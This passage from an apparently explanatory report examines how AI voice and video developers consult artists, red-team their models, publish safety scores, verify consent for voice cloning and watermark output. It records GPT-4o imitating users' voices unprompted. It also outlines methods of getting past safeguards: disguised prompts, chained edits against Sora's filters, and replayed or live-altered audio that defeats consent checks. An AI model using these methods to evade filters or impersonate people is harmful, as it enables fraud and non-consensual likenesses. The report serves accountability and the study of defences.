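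The singers' agreement mattered more than the Sora artists' feedback because each singer could keep their own voice out of the experiment, while OpenAI's testers could not prevent Sora's release. But agreeing to the experiment is different from agreeing to each song, and neither Google DeepMind nor YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI* mentioned a right for singers to approve the lyrics that Lyria wrote for their voices. YouTube did not disclose what it paid the singers, although it promised to develop ways of sharing revenue and giving credit.

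According to Rolling Stone India, the nine artists were signed to Universal, Warner and independent companies, and Universal had helped YouTube set up a Music AI Incubator that August. The incubator was a separate group of artists, songwriters and producers who advised on tools for their own work. YouTube credited their early sessions with shaping a set of these tools, including one that would turn a hummed tune into a guitar riff.

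This is a clearer account of the musicians' influence than Meta gave of its directors', but it concerns features that musicians wanted. YouTube did not report dropping or delaying any feature because of the incubator. In April 2025, Google DeepMind gave more US musicians access to the tools and to a new model, Lyria 2, and continued to collect their feedback (Google DeepMind, 2025).

In addition, only people Google had invited took part. The Batch's *Gemini’s Music Generator* notes that Google licensed the training data for its later model, Lyria 3, but had reportedly trained Lyria 2 on copyrighted recordings without permission. If so, Google was consulting some musicians about its tools while using others' recordings without permission.

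### What OpenAI told the studios about Sora 2

A developer consults people when it asks for their advice while its decision can still change. If it only tells them what it has already decided, it is notifying them, which may give them time to prepare but no say in the outcome. OpenAI consulted artists during their nine months of access to the first Sora, at least on matters like the watermark. Its contact with Hollywood before Sora 2 looks much more like notification.

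The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 September 2025, the day before the launch, that OpenAI had spent the past week telling talent agencies and film studios about Sora 2. The product could generate videos containing copyrighted material unless the rights holder opted out. A studio could ask OpenAI to leave out its characters, but OpenAI had already made the more important decision that rights holders had to act first. A week is also very little time for a large studio to list its characters and take legal advice, and OpenAI may never have contacted independent illustrators.

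OpenAI at first restricted the use of real people's likenesses more tightly than the use of studios' characters, which it allowed unless the owner objected. Its *Sora 2 System Card* describes a launch by limited invitation, with restrictions on uploading photorealistic images of people and on all video uploads.

OpenAI soon began to change course after complaints from the entertainment industry, and planned to let rights holders specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all". Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT* said it was unclear why such controls had not been available from the start. Studios would very likely have asked for them if OpenAI had consulted them earlier. OpenAI may have expected that request and preferred to launch first. In December, it announced a partnership with Disney.

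### Letting a neutral board choose the testers

Early testers depend on the company they are supposed to criticise, which decides whether to invite them, what they may publish and how long they can use the model. A tester who hopes for a grant or a screening has good reason to keep objections private. The Sora protesters gave up their access and, according to Elwes, any part in OpenAI's future programmes. Artists who had not joined the protest also lost access, at least temporarily.

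The choice of testers also affects the advice a developer receives. The protesters wrote in their letter that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they opposed the use of AI in art. Enthusiasts can judge whether a tool works well, but they are less suited to judging whether to release it, because the people with the strongest objections may never apply.

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large general-purpose AI models, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should choose who gets early access. For a video generator, such a board could invite visual-effects workers, actors and victims of deepfakes alongside the directors who want to use it. Critics would not need to stay on good terms with the developer to be chosen again.

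No developer of voice or video generators is publicly known to have tried this. Meta came closest by letting Blumhouse pick the filmmakers, but Blumhouse was a partner in the project and might profit from the technology. YouTube's work with Universal had a similar weakness. A record company can bargain for its artists, but it has its own commercial interests and does not represent musicians signed elsewhere.

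Someone would have to appoint and pay the board's members, and if the developer did, the board would still depend on it. The developer would also have to trust strangers with an unreleased product, and after the Sora protest it might insist on a veto. Companies racing to launch may also be unwilling to spend the time that careful selection takes.

Even an independent board would solve only part of the problem if the developer could still cut off testers' access or stop them from publishing. The universities that studied GPT-2 had better protection because OpenAI could block their papers only on safety grounds. If artists had similar terms and guaranteed access for a fixed period, they could show a model's failures as well as its successes. A developer could offer those terms without waiting for a board.

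## Red-teaming and the tests that set launch thresholds

Red-teaming can lead a developer to add a filter or remove a feature, and the prompts that testers write often become a test for later versions. The developer uses the results to decide what the system must block at launch, how often it must succeed and which features stay switched off. OpenAI has described this work in some detail for its voice and video models and published many of the scores, but neither of its Sora system cards gives the minimum score that a safeguard had to reach before launch.

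### How a red-teaming campaign works

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign with outside testers. Staff first choose the risks to investigate, and for each one they ask who might be harmed and who or what might cause the harm. The answers guide which testers the company recruits. OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for its image generator DALL-E 3. Testers can suggest further risks once they begin, but the company makes the first choice, and a subject that nobody raises may go untested.

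The developer then decides which version the testers will use. A version without safeguards lets them see what the model can do, and so how much the safeguards will have to stop. But it can be hard to use, and the results go out of date when the model improves. With partial safeguards in place, testers can look for gaps while engineers still have time to close them. Only the released product has every protection, including the monitoring and enforcement that follow a launch, but by then the public can use it too. A careful developer therefore needs several rounds of testing.

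Testers log each prompt with its output, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for that rating. Engineers need this record to reproduce the failure. Staff then check whether the output breaks a company policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write a new one or decide how the model should behave. If testers and staff disagree, the company makes the final decision.

After engineers change the model or its filters, testers can try the same attack again. Repeating this by hand is slow and expensive, so OpenAI turns some of the failures into automated tests. With DALL-E 3, testers had found gaps in the safeguards against sexual images, self-harm and misleading pictures. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the testers', then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably.

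An automated test is easy to rerun on every new version, but it mainly measures kinds of failure that people have already found. A high score can mean that the system is safe, or that attackers have moved on to something the test does not include. Ahmad and colleagues gave a similar warning about red-teaming in general, since products often change after testers finish. They also mentioned the strain on testers of looking at harmful material, and the danger that a newly discovered weakness will become known to people who want to exploit it.

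### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

OpenAI's fullest account of red-teaming one of its voice or video models is for GPT-4o, which can listen to a user and reply in speech. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers took part between early March and late June 2024. They had backgrounds in 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

The campaign had four phases. Ten people tried an early version in single exchanges, and 30 then tested longer conversations with the first safeguards in place. In the third phase, 65 people tested improved safeguards. In the fourth, 65 used the iPhone app to speak in real time with final release candidates. The phases add up to 170 places, so if there were close to 100 testers in total, many took part in more than one phase and could check whether earlier failures still occurred.

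During testing, GPT-4o occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. Voice Engine needed someone to supply a recording of the person to imitate, but GPT-4o receives one whenever a user speaks to it. Ahmad and colleagues linked the fault to fraud and impersonation. They also regarded it as an ordinary product defect, because the assistant is supposed to keep to its preset voice.

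OpenAI limited GPT-4o to preset voices that it had created with actors. The discovery of the imitation supports that decision but may not have caused it. OpenAI announced the limit on 7 June 2024, while red-teaming was still going on, and said it was consistent with its caution over Voice Engine. It did not say when anyone first heard the imitation. The testers more clearly influenced the system that enforces the limit, because Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red-teaming data informed the safeguards and tests for detecting a wrong voice.

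That system has two parts. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples in which the correct reply used the chosen voice. A separate classifier checks the speech as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice does not match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were justified, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

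OpenAI did not say how many samples it had used or what made a deviation meaningful. A perfect score means less when the sample is small. If a classifier misses nothing in 100 random samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. After 1,000 samples, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. OpenAI also warned that it might cut off more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English. The precision figures do not measure how often this happens, because they leave out the harmless conversations that the classifier allowed to continue.

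OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The released version also answered more of the permitted requests, such as naming the speaker of a famous quotation, with the share rising from 70% to 83%. Better training can therefore reduce both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals, whereas moving a classifier's threshold usually reduces one and increases the other.

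OpenAI also used Voice Engine, which it was withholding from the public, to turn written safety tests into spoken ones for GPT-4o. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time in speech, compared with 95% in text. It wrongly refused 18% of harmless requests in speech and 19% in text. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic questions may not capture the background noise, overlapping voices and varied intonation of real conversations.

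### The first Sora campaign

In early 2024, OpenAI tested a version of Sora without production safeguards. From September to December that year, outside testers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from successive versions of the product and its safeguards. The artists with early access made over 30 times as many requests, but probably few of those came close to the limits of what was allowed.

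The red-teamers made direct and disguised requests for forbidden material, uploaded pictures and videos, and used Sora's editing tools. OpenAI reported that some innocent-looking contexts weakened the safeguards against sexual content until it added more safeguards. The testers also found that people could turn a harmless upload into sexual, violent or deceptive material, and that protections which stopped a single request could fail over a series of edits.

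A developer can often block a disguised request by adding examples to a filter. A series of edits is harder to stop because each step may look acceptable by itself, so the filter has to check what the user made earlier.

OpenAI responded by adjusting its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. It also closed gaps in its upload checks and applied stricter moderation to uploads that included people. But testing continued into December and OpenAI launched Sora on December 9, so engineers had very little time to fix anything testers found in the last days. OpenAI did not say how many failures the testers found, how many remained at launch or whether any finding could have delayed the launch.

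It did publish some scores. On about 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content that the system should have blocked, the checks on prompts and uploads stopped 97.25%. The whole system, including the checks on finished videos, stopped 97.59%, a difference of less than one sample. About five samples got through. With a test this small, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, if the samples were selected at random.

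A filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80% on about 500 cases, which OpenAI based on synthetic prompts. It is unclear how closely those prompts resembled what a real propagandist would write.

### The under-18 classifier

OpenAI also built a classifier to recognise children in images. The company's policy was to reject realistic images of children but allow non-sexual cartoons and drawings of them. OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images and published the counts, so readers can recompute the results.

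| Type of image | Images | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Published accuracy | Accuracy from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

The overall figures are correct. Recall is 1,555 divided by 1,589, or 97.86%, and precision is 1,555 divided by the 1,921 images the classifier flagged, or 80.95%. But OpenAI seems to have swapped the two accuracy figures for adults, apart from a tiny rounding difference. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of the realistic adults, while the published figure implies only 0.7%. This small error makes the classifier look better than it was at recognising the adults whose pictures customers might want to use.

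Most of the classifier's errors involved drawings. It wrongly flagged 366 images, and 323 of them showed fictitious children, such as cartoon characters. Without those 323, its precision would have been 97.3%. It wrongly flagged about three in ten images of fictitious children. It also missed about one in 47 images of realistic children, which is the more serious error.

Precision also depends on the share of uploads that show children. Realistic images of children made up nearly a third of the test images, but their share of real uploads could be much smaller. If 100 of 10,000 realistic uploads showed a child, the classifier would, at the same error rates, catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 260 adults, so only about 27% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledged that such models may underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups, but it did not publish results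 by group.

### Sora 2's campaign and test

OpenAI published a much shorter account of red-teaming when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025. In the system card's overview, OpenAI mentioned only internal red-teamers, but three pages later it described work with external testers from its Red Team Network. Both groups may well have taken part. OpenAI did not say how many testers, countries or generations the campaign involved, or when it took place.

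The external testers covered sexual content, extremism, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, youth safety and the use of people's likenesses. As with the first Sora, OpenAI used their findings to adjust prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds. The testers also suggested improvements for "future iterations", so some of their advice may have come too late for the launch.

For its automated test, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts through red-teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to carry out every request. It then graded the outputs and tested whether the product's safeguards, which scan video frames, captions and audio transcripts, blocked the right ones. The unrestricted version is necessary because a model that refused a forbidden request would produce no harmful video for the safeguards to catch.

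For each category, OpenAI published the safeguards' recall and the share of harmless videos they allowed. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the over-refusal rate.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked (recall) | Harmless videos allowed | Harmless videos blocked (over-refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 2.40% |
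| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 0.89% |

Self-harm has the highest recall and the highest over-refusal, as one would expect from a strict threshold. But the safeguards did better on both measures when sexual content involved a likeness than when it did not, so the thresholds cannot explain all the differences. The prompts or the classifiers probably differed too. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in each category, or separate scores for fraud, non-sexual impersonation or sexual content involving minors.

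Outsiders can no longer check the scores against the public product. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

### What a score of 98.40% means in use

A score's practical effect depends on how many requests people make. Suppose Sora 2 received 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them asked for forbidden sexual content with a person's likeness. OpenAI did not publish the real share. With a recall of 98.40%, the safeguards would miss 16 of the 1,000 violating requests. They would also block 2.40% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 24,000.

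The safeguards would block 24,960 requests, of which only 984, about 4%, would be violating. With the self-harm scores instead, the safeguards would let through about 3 violating requests and block about 54,000 harmless ones. A developer can reasonably accept many wrongful blocks to prevent a single sexual video of an identifiable person, because such a video can do lasting harm and a wrongful block usually wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. But blocking about 24,000 harmless requests also gives the developer a commercial reason to relax the threshold.

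These estimates are rough. The harmless videos in the test probably came from prompts closer to the forbidden ones than everyday requests are, so the safeguards might block fewer than 24,000 harmless videos in practice. OpenAI also blocked some prompts before Sora 2 made a video, which could reduce the number of harmful videos that passed, but attackers could use methods the testers had not tried, which would increase it.

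The score also describes a single attempt, but a determined user can make many. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that has blocked a request will probably block it again, so someone who repeats the same words 50 times is likely to do worse than the formula suggests. Someone who learns from each refusal may do better. The developer can also cut the attempts short by suspending an account after several blocked requests. The 55% is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows why a developer has to monitor account behavior as well as check each video.

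### What Google has published

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that generates and edits video with sound, available through services including the Gemini app and YouTube. Specialist teams outside the development team looked for weaknesses by hand, and Google also used automated red-teaming at a larger scale. The testing covered both deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests. As published in May 2026, the card doesn't include safety scores or the number of testers or prompts.

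The card describes one restriction at launch. Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person says in an existing video, but Google DeepMind wrote that it was restricting this capability "for now" while it worked out how to offer it safely. It did not link the decision to a red-team finding. Testers may have found a specific failure, or Google may have considered the capability too risky from the start.

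Google had said more about who reviewed the evidence for Veo 3, another of its video models. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* describes red-teaming by internal and external specialists, and separate tests by a group outside the development team. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the results. Google wrote in its *Veo 3 Tech Report* that it had tested the model before release partly to "inform decision-making". OpenAI named no comparable council in its two Sora cards. A separate reviewer is useful because the people who built a model have an interest in releasing it, although Google's council is still part of the company.

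### Scope, reporting and consequences

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what developers should report. Every exercise uncovered risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They warned that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection.

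They relied on public information and acknowledged that companies may do more in private. Their six cases were also about language models, so the voice and video campaigns are a useful test of the criticism.

| Published information | GPT-4o's voice | First Sora | Sora 2 | Gemini Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External testers | More than 100 | In nine countries | Took part, number not given | Not stated |
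| Dates of the campaign | March to June 2024 | September to December 2024, after earlier tests | Not given | Not given |
| Outputs tested | Not given | More than 15,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Safety scores | Yes | Yes, for some risks | Yes, in six categories | None |
| Minimum scores for launch | Not given for voice safeguards | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The criticism of reporting is well founded. The two companies disclosed different things, and OpenAI's disclosures varied between models. For Sora 2, it gave fewer details about its testers than it had for the first Sora, but published over-refusal rates for more kinds of content.

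This inconsistency makes it hard to compare models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past a system's defences, is a valid measure of safety. The first version of Sora stopped 97.59% of the nudity and suggestive samples, while Sora 2's safeguards caught 96.04% of sexual content without a likeness. OpenAI used different prompts and categories in the two tests, and the later prompts may have been harder, so the figures don't show which version was safer.

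OpenAI did better on scope, since it listed the kinds of content that testers examined in all three campaigns, but it did not publish how much effort went into each kind. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to produce. The 15,000 Sora generations could have the same weakness if most covered a few obvious subjects. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the main aim of red-teaming is to cover the whole range of possible harms, but finds that the field still "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

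*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on how models behave and neglecting the systems and societies in which people use them. In the first Sora system card, OpenAI gives the example of a protest video, which may be a scene from a film or, with a false caption, disinformation. Testers can check whether Sora will generate the video, but not how people will use it.

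Red-teaming led OpenAI to strengthen Sora's filters and helped it build GPT-4o's voice check. But OpenAI still released all three models, as the developers in the six earlier cases had released theirs. When OpenAI cancelled the launch of Voice Engine's custom voices in March 2024, it credited feedback from outside groups and did not mention red-teamers. Releasing a model after repairs may be right if the repairs work, but without a minimum score, outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the launch.

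Feffer and colleagues saw a conflict of interest behind this pattern. Employees may never recommend blocking their own company's product, while outside testers can recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. They suggested mixed teams and a way to disclose what the testers recommended and what the developer did about it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) addresses the same problem by drawing on computer security, where testers are responsible for reporting the flaws they find and the organisations they test are responsible for being willing to hear about them. Under such an arrangement, OpenAI might have told Sora 2's testers which of their suggestions it was postponing and why.

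Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI, who thanked Feffer for his comments on their paper, accepted part of the criticism and agreed that red-teaming is not enough by itself. Their best argument for it is that people can discover risks for which no test yet exists. GPT-4o's imitation of its users is a good example, because few people would have thought to write a test for it beforehand. Feffer and colleagues had also found that red-teamers in all six of their cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

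Ahmad and colleagues also wrote that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. For a video generator, a standards body could choose the test prompts and set a minimum recall and a maximum rate of over-refusal before the developer saw any results. It would have to keep some prompts secret so that developers couldn't tune their filters to the test. Ten months after the paper appeared, OpenAI published Sora 2's scores without a threshold, either its own or one set by others.

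## Consent checks, watermarks and origin records as conditions of access

A filter can detect sexual or violent content in a video, but not whether the person shown agreed to appear. Developers who offer voice cloning or videos of real people may therefore require evidence of a person's consent before the model copies their voice or likeness, and may add watermarks or origin records to the output. These safeguards let a company offer a capability it might otherwise withhold, sometimes only to approved customers.

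### How a spoken consent check works

Most spoken checks need two recordings, one of the speaker reading a text set by the company and one for the model to copy. xAI's *Custom Voices*, the announcement of its voice-cloning service, describes how the comparison works. Software transcribes the reading and checks the words. It then turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers representing the characteristics of a voice, and measures how closely the two match. If the words and voices both pass, the customer gets a cloned voice that can read any text aloud.

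The check tests whether the required words and the voice sample are in the same voice. It does not identify the speaker, so an impostor with two matching fake recordings could pass. It also cannot establish whether the speaker understood what the customer would do with the clone.

OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft each use a version of this check, and OpenAI also lets customers create a voice without any recording.

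| Service | What the customer supplies | What the company checks | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voice from a recording | A spoken consent phrase and a sample of up to 60 seconds | The exact words, and whether both recordings have the same speaker | Whether a live person spoke |
| OpenAI, voice from a description | A written description | No consent, because there is no speaker to ask | Whether the voice resembles a real person |
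| xAI's web console | A passphrase read live and about a minute of speech | The words, in real time, and the similarity of the voices | Whether the live voice is itself synthetic |
| Microsoft's personal voice | A consent statement and about a minute of speech | The speaker's voice and the customer's planned use | Whether a live person spoke, if the customer uploads the statement |

### OpenAI's two ways to make a voice

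Before OpenAI clones a voice, the speaker must state in one of 16 languages that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. Each organisation can make up to 20 voices from recordings.

A fixed sentence is a clearer statement of consent than the random text OpenAI was testing in 2024, but an impostor can make a fake recording of it in advance with another company's cloning tool. A developer could get clear consent and make advance faking harder by asking for the consent sentence followed by a few random words.

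The sentence also names OpenAI but not the customer. If an actor later complained that a company had cloned them without permission, the recording alone would not show which company they had meant to work with.

OpenAI therefore relies on its choice of customers as well as on the recording. Its developer guide did not list the eligibility criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI investigates how a customer will use the voice or mainly confirms that the business is real.

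OpenAI has been much freer with voices made from a description. According to the French site menow.fr, it opened its prompt-to-voice tool to all API customers on 16 October 2026. A customer describes qualities such as age, accent, pitch and raspiness, and the tool generates a matching voice for use with GPT-Live, OpenAI's conversational voice model. Each organisation can save up to 100 such voices, including any that its software creates for its own customers. OpenAI had forbidden Voice Engine's partners to offer anything similar.

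This division makes sense because a description helps a fraudster much less than a recording does, but some risk remains. OpenAI bans requests for a named person's voice, but someone could still describe a celebrity's voice without giving the name. OpenAI also advises customers to change one quality at a time and listen to the result, which is how an impersonator would try to get closer to a target. It warns that the voices may not be unique, so one could resemble a real person's by accident.

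### Live passphrases and approved uses

xAI's check is harder to prepare for because the speaker reads the passphrase while the software listens. The company claimed that customers could not clone a voice from an existing recording, or clone anyone else's voice.

xAI's other documents cast doubt on the first claim. In *Clone your voice*, xAI invites customers to upload a short existing recording or make one in the browser, though the upload may still have to match a live passphrase. xAI's developer instructions, also titled *Custom Voices*, describe another route for companies on an Enterprise plan. As of May 2026, their software had to send only an audio file, and the instructions listed no field for a passphrase. xAI may check these customers another way, such as by contract. If it does not, the protection it advertised covers people using the website but not Enterprise customers using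 this route.

A live reading is also weaker evidence than it used to be. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan cited a study by the security company NCC Group, which found that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could obtain tools that change a speaker's voice during a conversation. An impostor might therefore read xAI's passphrase through such a tool and then record the sample in the same false voice. xAI's announcement reported no test of its check against this attack.

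Microsoft puts more weight on what the customer intends to do. Its personal voice service is for businesses whose users want to clone their own voices in an app, and it restricts the API to eligible customers with approved uses. Each speaker must record a statement that names them and the company that will use the synthetic voice. This makes the recording better evidence in a dispute than OpenAI's sentence, and harder to reuse for another company.

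However, the customer can upload the statement as a finished file, so Microsoft cannot be sure that anyone spoke it live. *Limited Access*, which covers Microsoft's related custom neural voice service, says the company reserves the right to use speaker recognition to compare the statement with the training audio. Microsoft also keeps the statement and the voice model for security, which could help an investigator after a complaint.

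ElevenLabs requires technical verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool, and its *Verify PVC verification captcha* shows that the user has to submit a recording. But in March 2025 customers could make a quicker clone after ticking a box. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* put the price at $5. The stricter check therefore applied to the product that fraudsters needed less, since a criminal who needs a few frightening seconds of a relative's voice has little use for the professional version.

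### Lists of voices that nobody may copy

OpenAI had called for a list of protected voices before any wide release of synthetic speech. Unlike a consent check, such a list works without the speaker's involvement.

ElevenLabs has a blocklist of voices, which it calls "no-go voices". ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* presents it as a way to prevent misinformation and says the company was still extending it to more languages. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* reports that it blocks the voices of hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities. The company also monitors people who try to generate a blocked voice and acts against them. Monitoring can be useful even when the filter works, because someone blocked from cloning a senator may next try a less famous person who is not on the list.

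ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices did not work reliably at first. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the outlet had cloned Biden's voice despite the block.

In April 2026 Hassan asked ElevenLabs for figures that would show how well the list works now: how many attempts to clone listed voices it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, how many users had succeeded anyway, and what percentage of attempts it thought it blocked. The last figure is hard to produce because a company does not know about the attempts it missed. ElevenLabs could estimate it by hiring testers to try to clone listed voices with altered samples, and could publish the result, as OpenAI did for Sora 2's filters.

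### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products for the public, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a review of voice cloning from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

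The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to do so, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the audio was publicly accessible, the kind of material a fraudster would use.

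The other two companies had stronger consent checks. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got past this by playing the audio from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken consent statement, which an impostor would have to fake with another cloning service.

The security of one company's consent check depends on its competitors. As long as any good cloning tool requires only a ticked box as proof of consent, an impostor can use it to fake the spoken consent statement that a stricter company requires. The impostor would already have a working clone by then, so they would gain little from the stricter company's tool unless its voices were better or the company's customers were more trusted. A strict check therefore protects the company's reputation more than it protects the person whose voice someone wants to copy.

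Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* pointed out that the sample was small, some of the information came from the companies themselves, and not all of them replied. These limits weaken any claim about the whole industry or how often checks fail, but they matter less for the main finding, since one successful clone is enough to show that a consent checkbox does not prevent cloning without consent. An earlier review of eight services by the news outlet Proof, which Hassan also cited, found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent.

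According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs replied by listing its other safeguards, including customer screening, a list of protected voices, a spoken test and C2PA metadata. Screening and metadata may help someone trace a clone after it has caused harm, but neither establishes that the speaker agreed. Consumer Reports recommended that companies ask for a unique consent statement and add watermarks. According to Hassan's letter, Consumer Reports also wanted companies to learn more about their customers' identities.

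Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The federation, an advocacy group, tested Speechify again with law students from the University of California, Los Angeles. By then, Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud, but the testers found that it accepted a recording with entirely different words. They cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. The service also read out scripts based on well-known frauds, including a call from a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail.

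The group filed the complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in July 2026 (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). It asked them to act against Speechify, so its description of the company is far from neutral. But the test of the script is simple, and anyone with an account could have repeated it.

Eight weeks later, Speechify stopped accepting a name and an email address as consent in its API. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker now reads a single-use phrase that soon expires, and Speechify checks both the words and the voice. The company gave customers much less than its usual 12 months to adapt because it considered cloning without such a check "a safety liability".

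This is a substantial improvement on a ticked box, and it came 18 months after Consumer Reports described the problem. Speechify's instructions do not mention the complaint, so the timing suggests outside pressure but does not prove it. The instructions cover only the API, while the federation tested the website. Voices that customers had already cloned were unaffected, including any made without permission.

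### Sora 2: from the person's own recording to the user's word

Video needs a different kind of check because photographs of people's faces are easy to find. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it let people add themselves to videos through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters". Users briefly recorded their face and voice in the app, and OpenAI used the recording to confirm their identity and capture the likeness that Sora would reproduce.

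The user then decided who else could put that likeness in a video. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the user could withdraw access at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI blocked depictions of public figures who had not joined through this feature.

This gave people more control than a spoken consent phrase does. A voice actor who reads OpenAI's phrase agrees once and may never hear what the clone says. A Sora user could change their mind, or notice that a friend was making something cruel before the friend posted it. By March 2026, users could also choose stricter settings that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

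The controls still worked mostly after the fact. Someone who let all their friends use their likeness had not approved any particular video, and had to keep checking for ones they disliked. Withdrawing access would not remove copies that others had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic images of people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) describes a looser rule that let users animate photographs of people if they declared that they had the right to upload the picture and that everyone in it had consented. OpenAI suggested family and friends as subjects.

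The declaration came from the person making the video, so it had the same weakness as the ticked boxes in Consumer Reports' test. OpenAI did not describe any message to the people in the photograph. Without a character of their own in the video, they also could not see its drafts and had no permission they could revoke.

The looser rule has a reasonable justification. A parent who wants to animate an old family photograph cannot ask a dead grandparent to record a video in the app, and most such videos are harmless. OpenAI tried to limit the risk by applying stricter filters to these videos than to characters, with still stricter ones for children and people who looked young. It also kept a watermark on every such video that users shared. But these filters check what happens in the video. If someone animates an ex-partner having dinner with a stranger, the scene may break no rule about sex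 or violence, and only the ex-partner could say they had not agreed to it.

OpenAI published this description about a month before it closed Sora. The description included no figures on how many uploads people had reported or how often a declaration had turned out to be false.

### Watermarks, C2PA metadata and search tools

Developers use four kinds of evidence to identify which system made a file, which helps when a consent check fails or someone misuses a likeness they were allowed to copy.

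| Evidence | How people read it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | By looking at the video | Someone can crop it, cover it or add a fake one to a real video |
| Invisible watermark | With a detector made for that watermark | Compression or heavy editing may weaken it |
| C2PA metadata | With software that reads the record and checks its signature | A screen recording creates a new file without it |
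| The developer's search tools | By asking the developer to look for a match | An altered copy may not match, and outsiders depend on the company |

A valid C2PA signature is strong evidence that a particular system produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it isn't evidence of consent. A Sora video of someone who never agreed to appear could have valid metadata and a clear watermark.

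OpenAI combined several of these methods for Sora. It embedded C2PA metadata in every video and kept internal tools that searched for matching images and sound. At launch, it also put a visible watermark on every video. By March 2026, it said that every video had visible and invisible signals, but a few lines later it wrote that "many outputs" had the visible, moving watermark with the creator's name. It did not explain which videos lacked that watermark.

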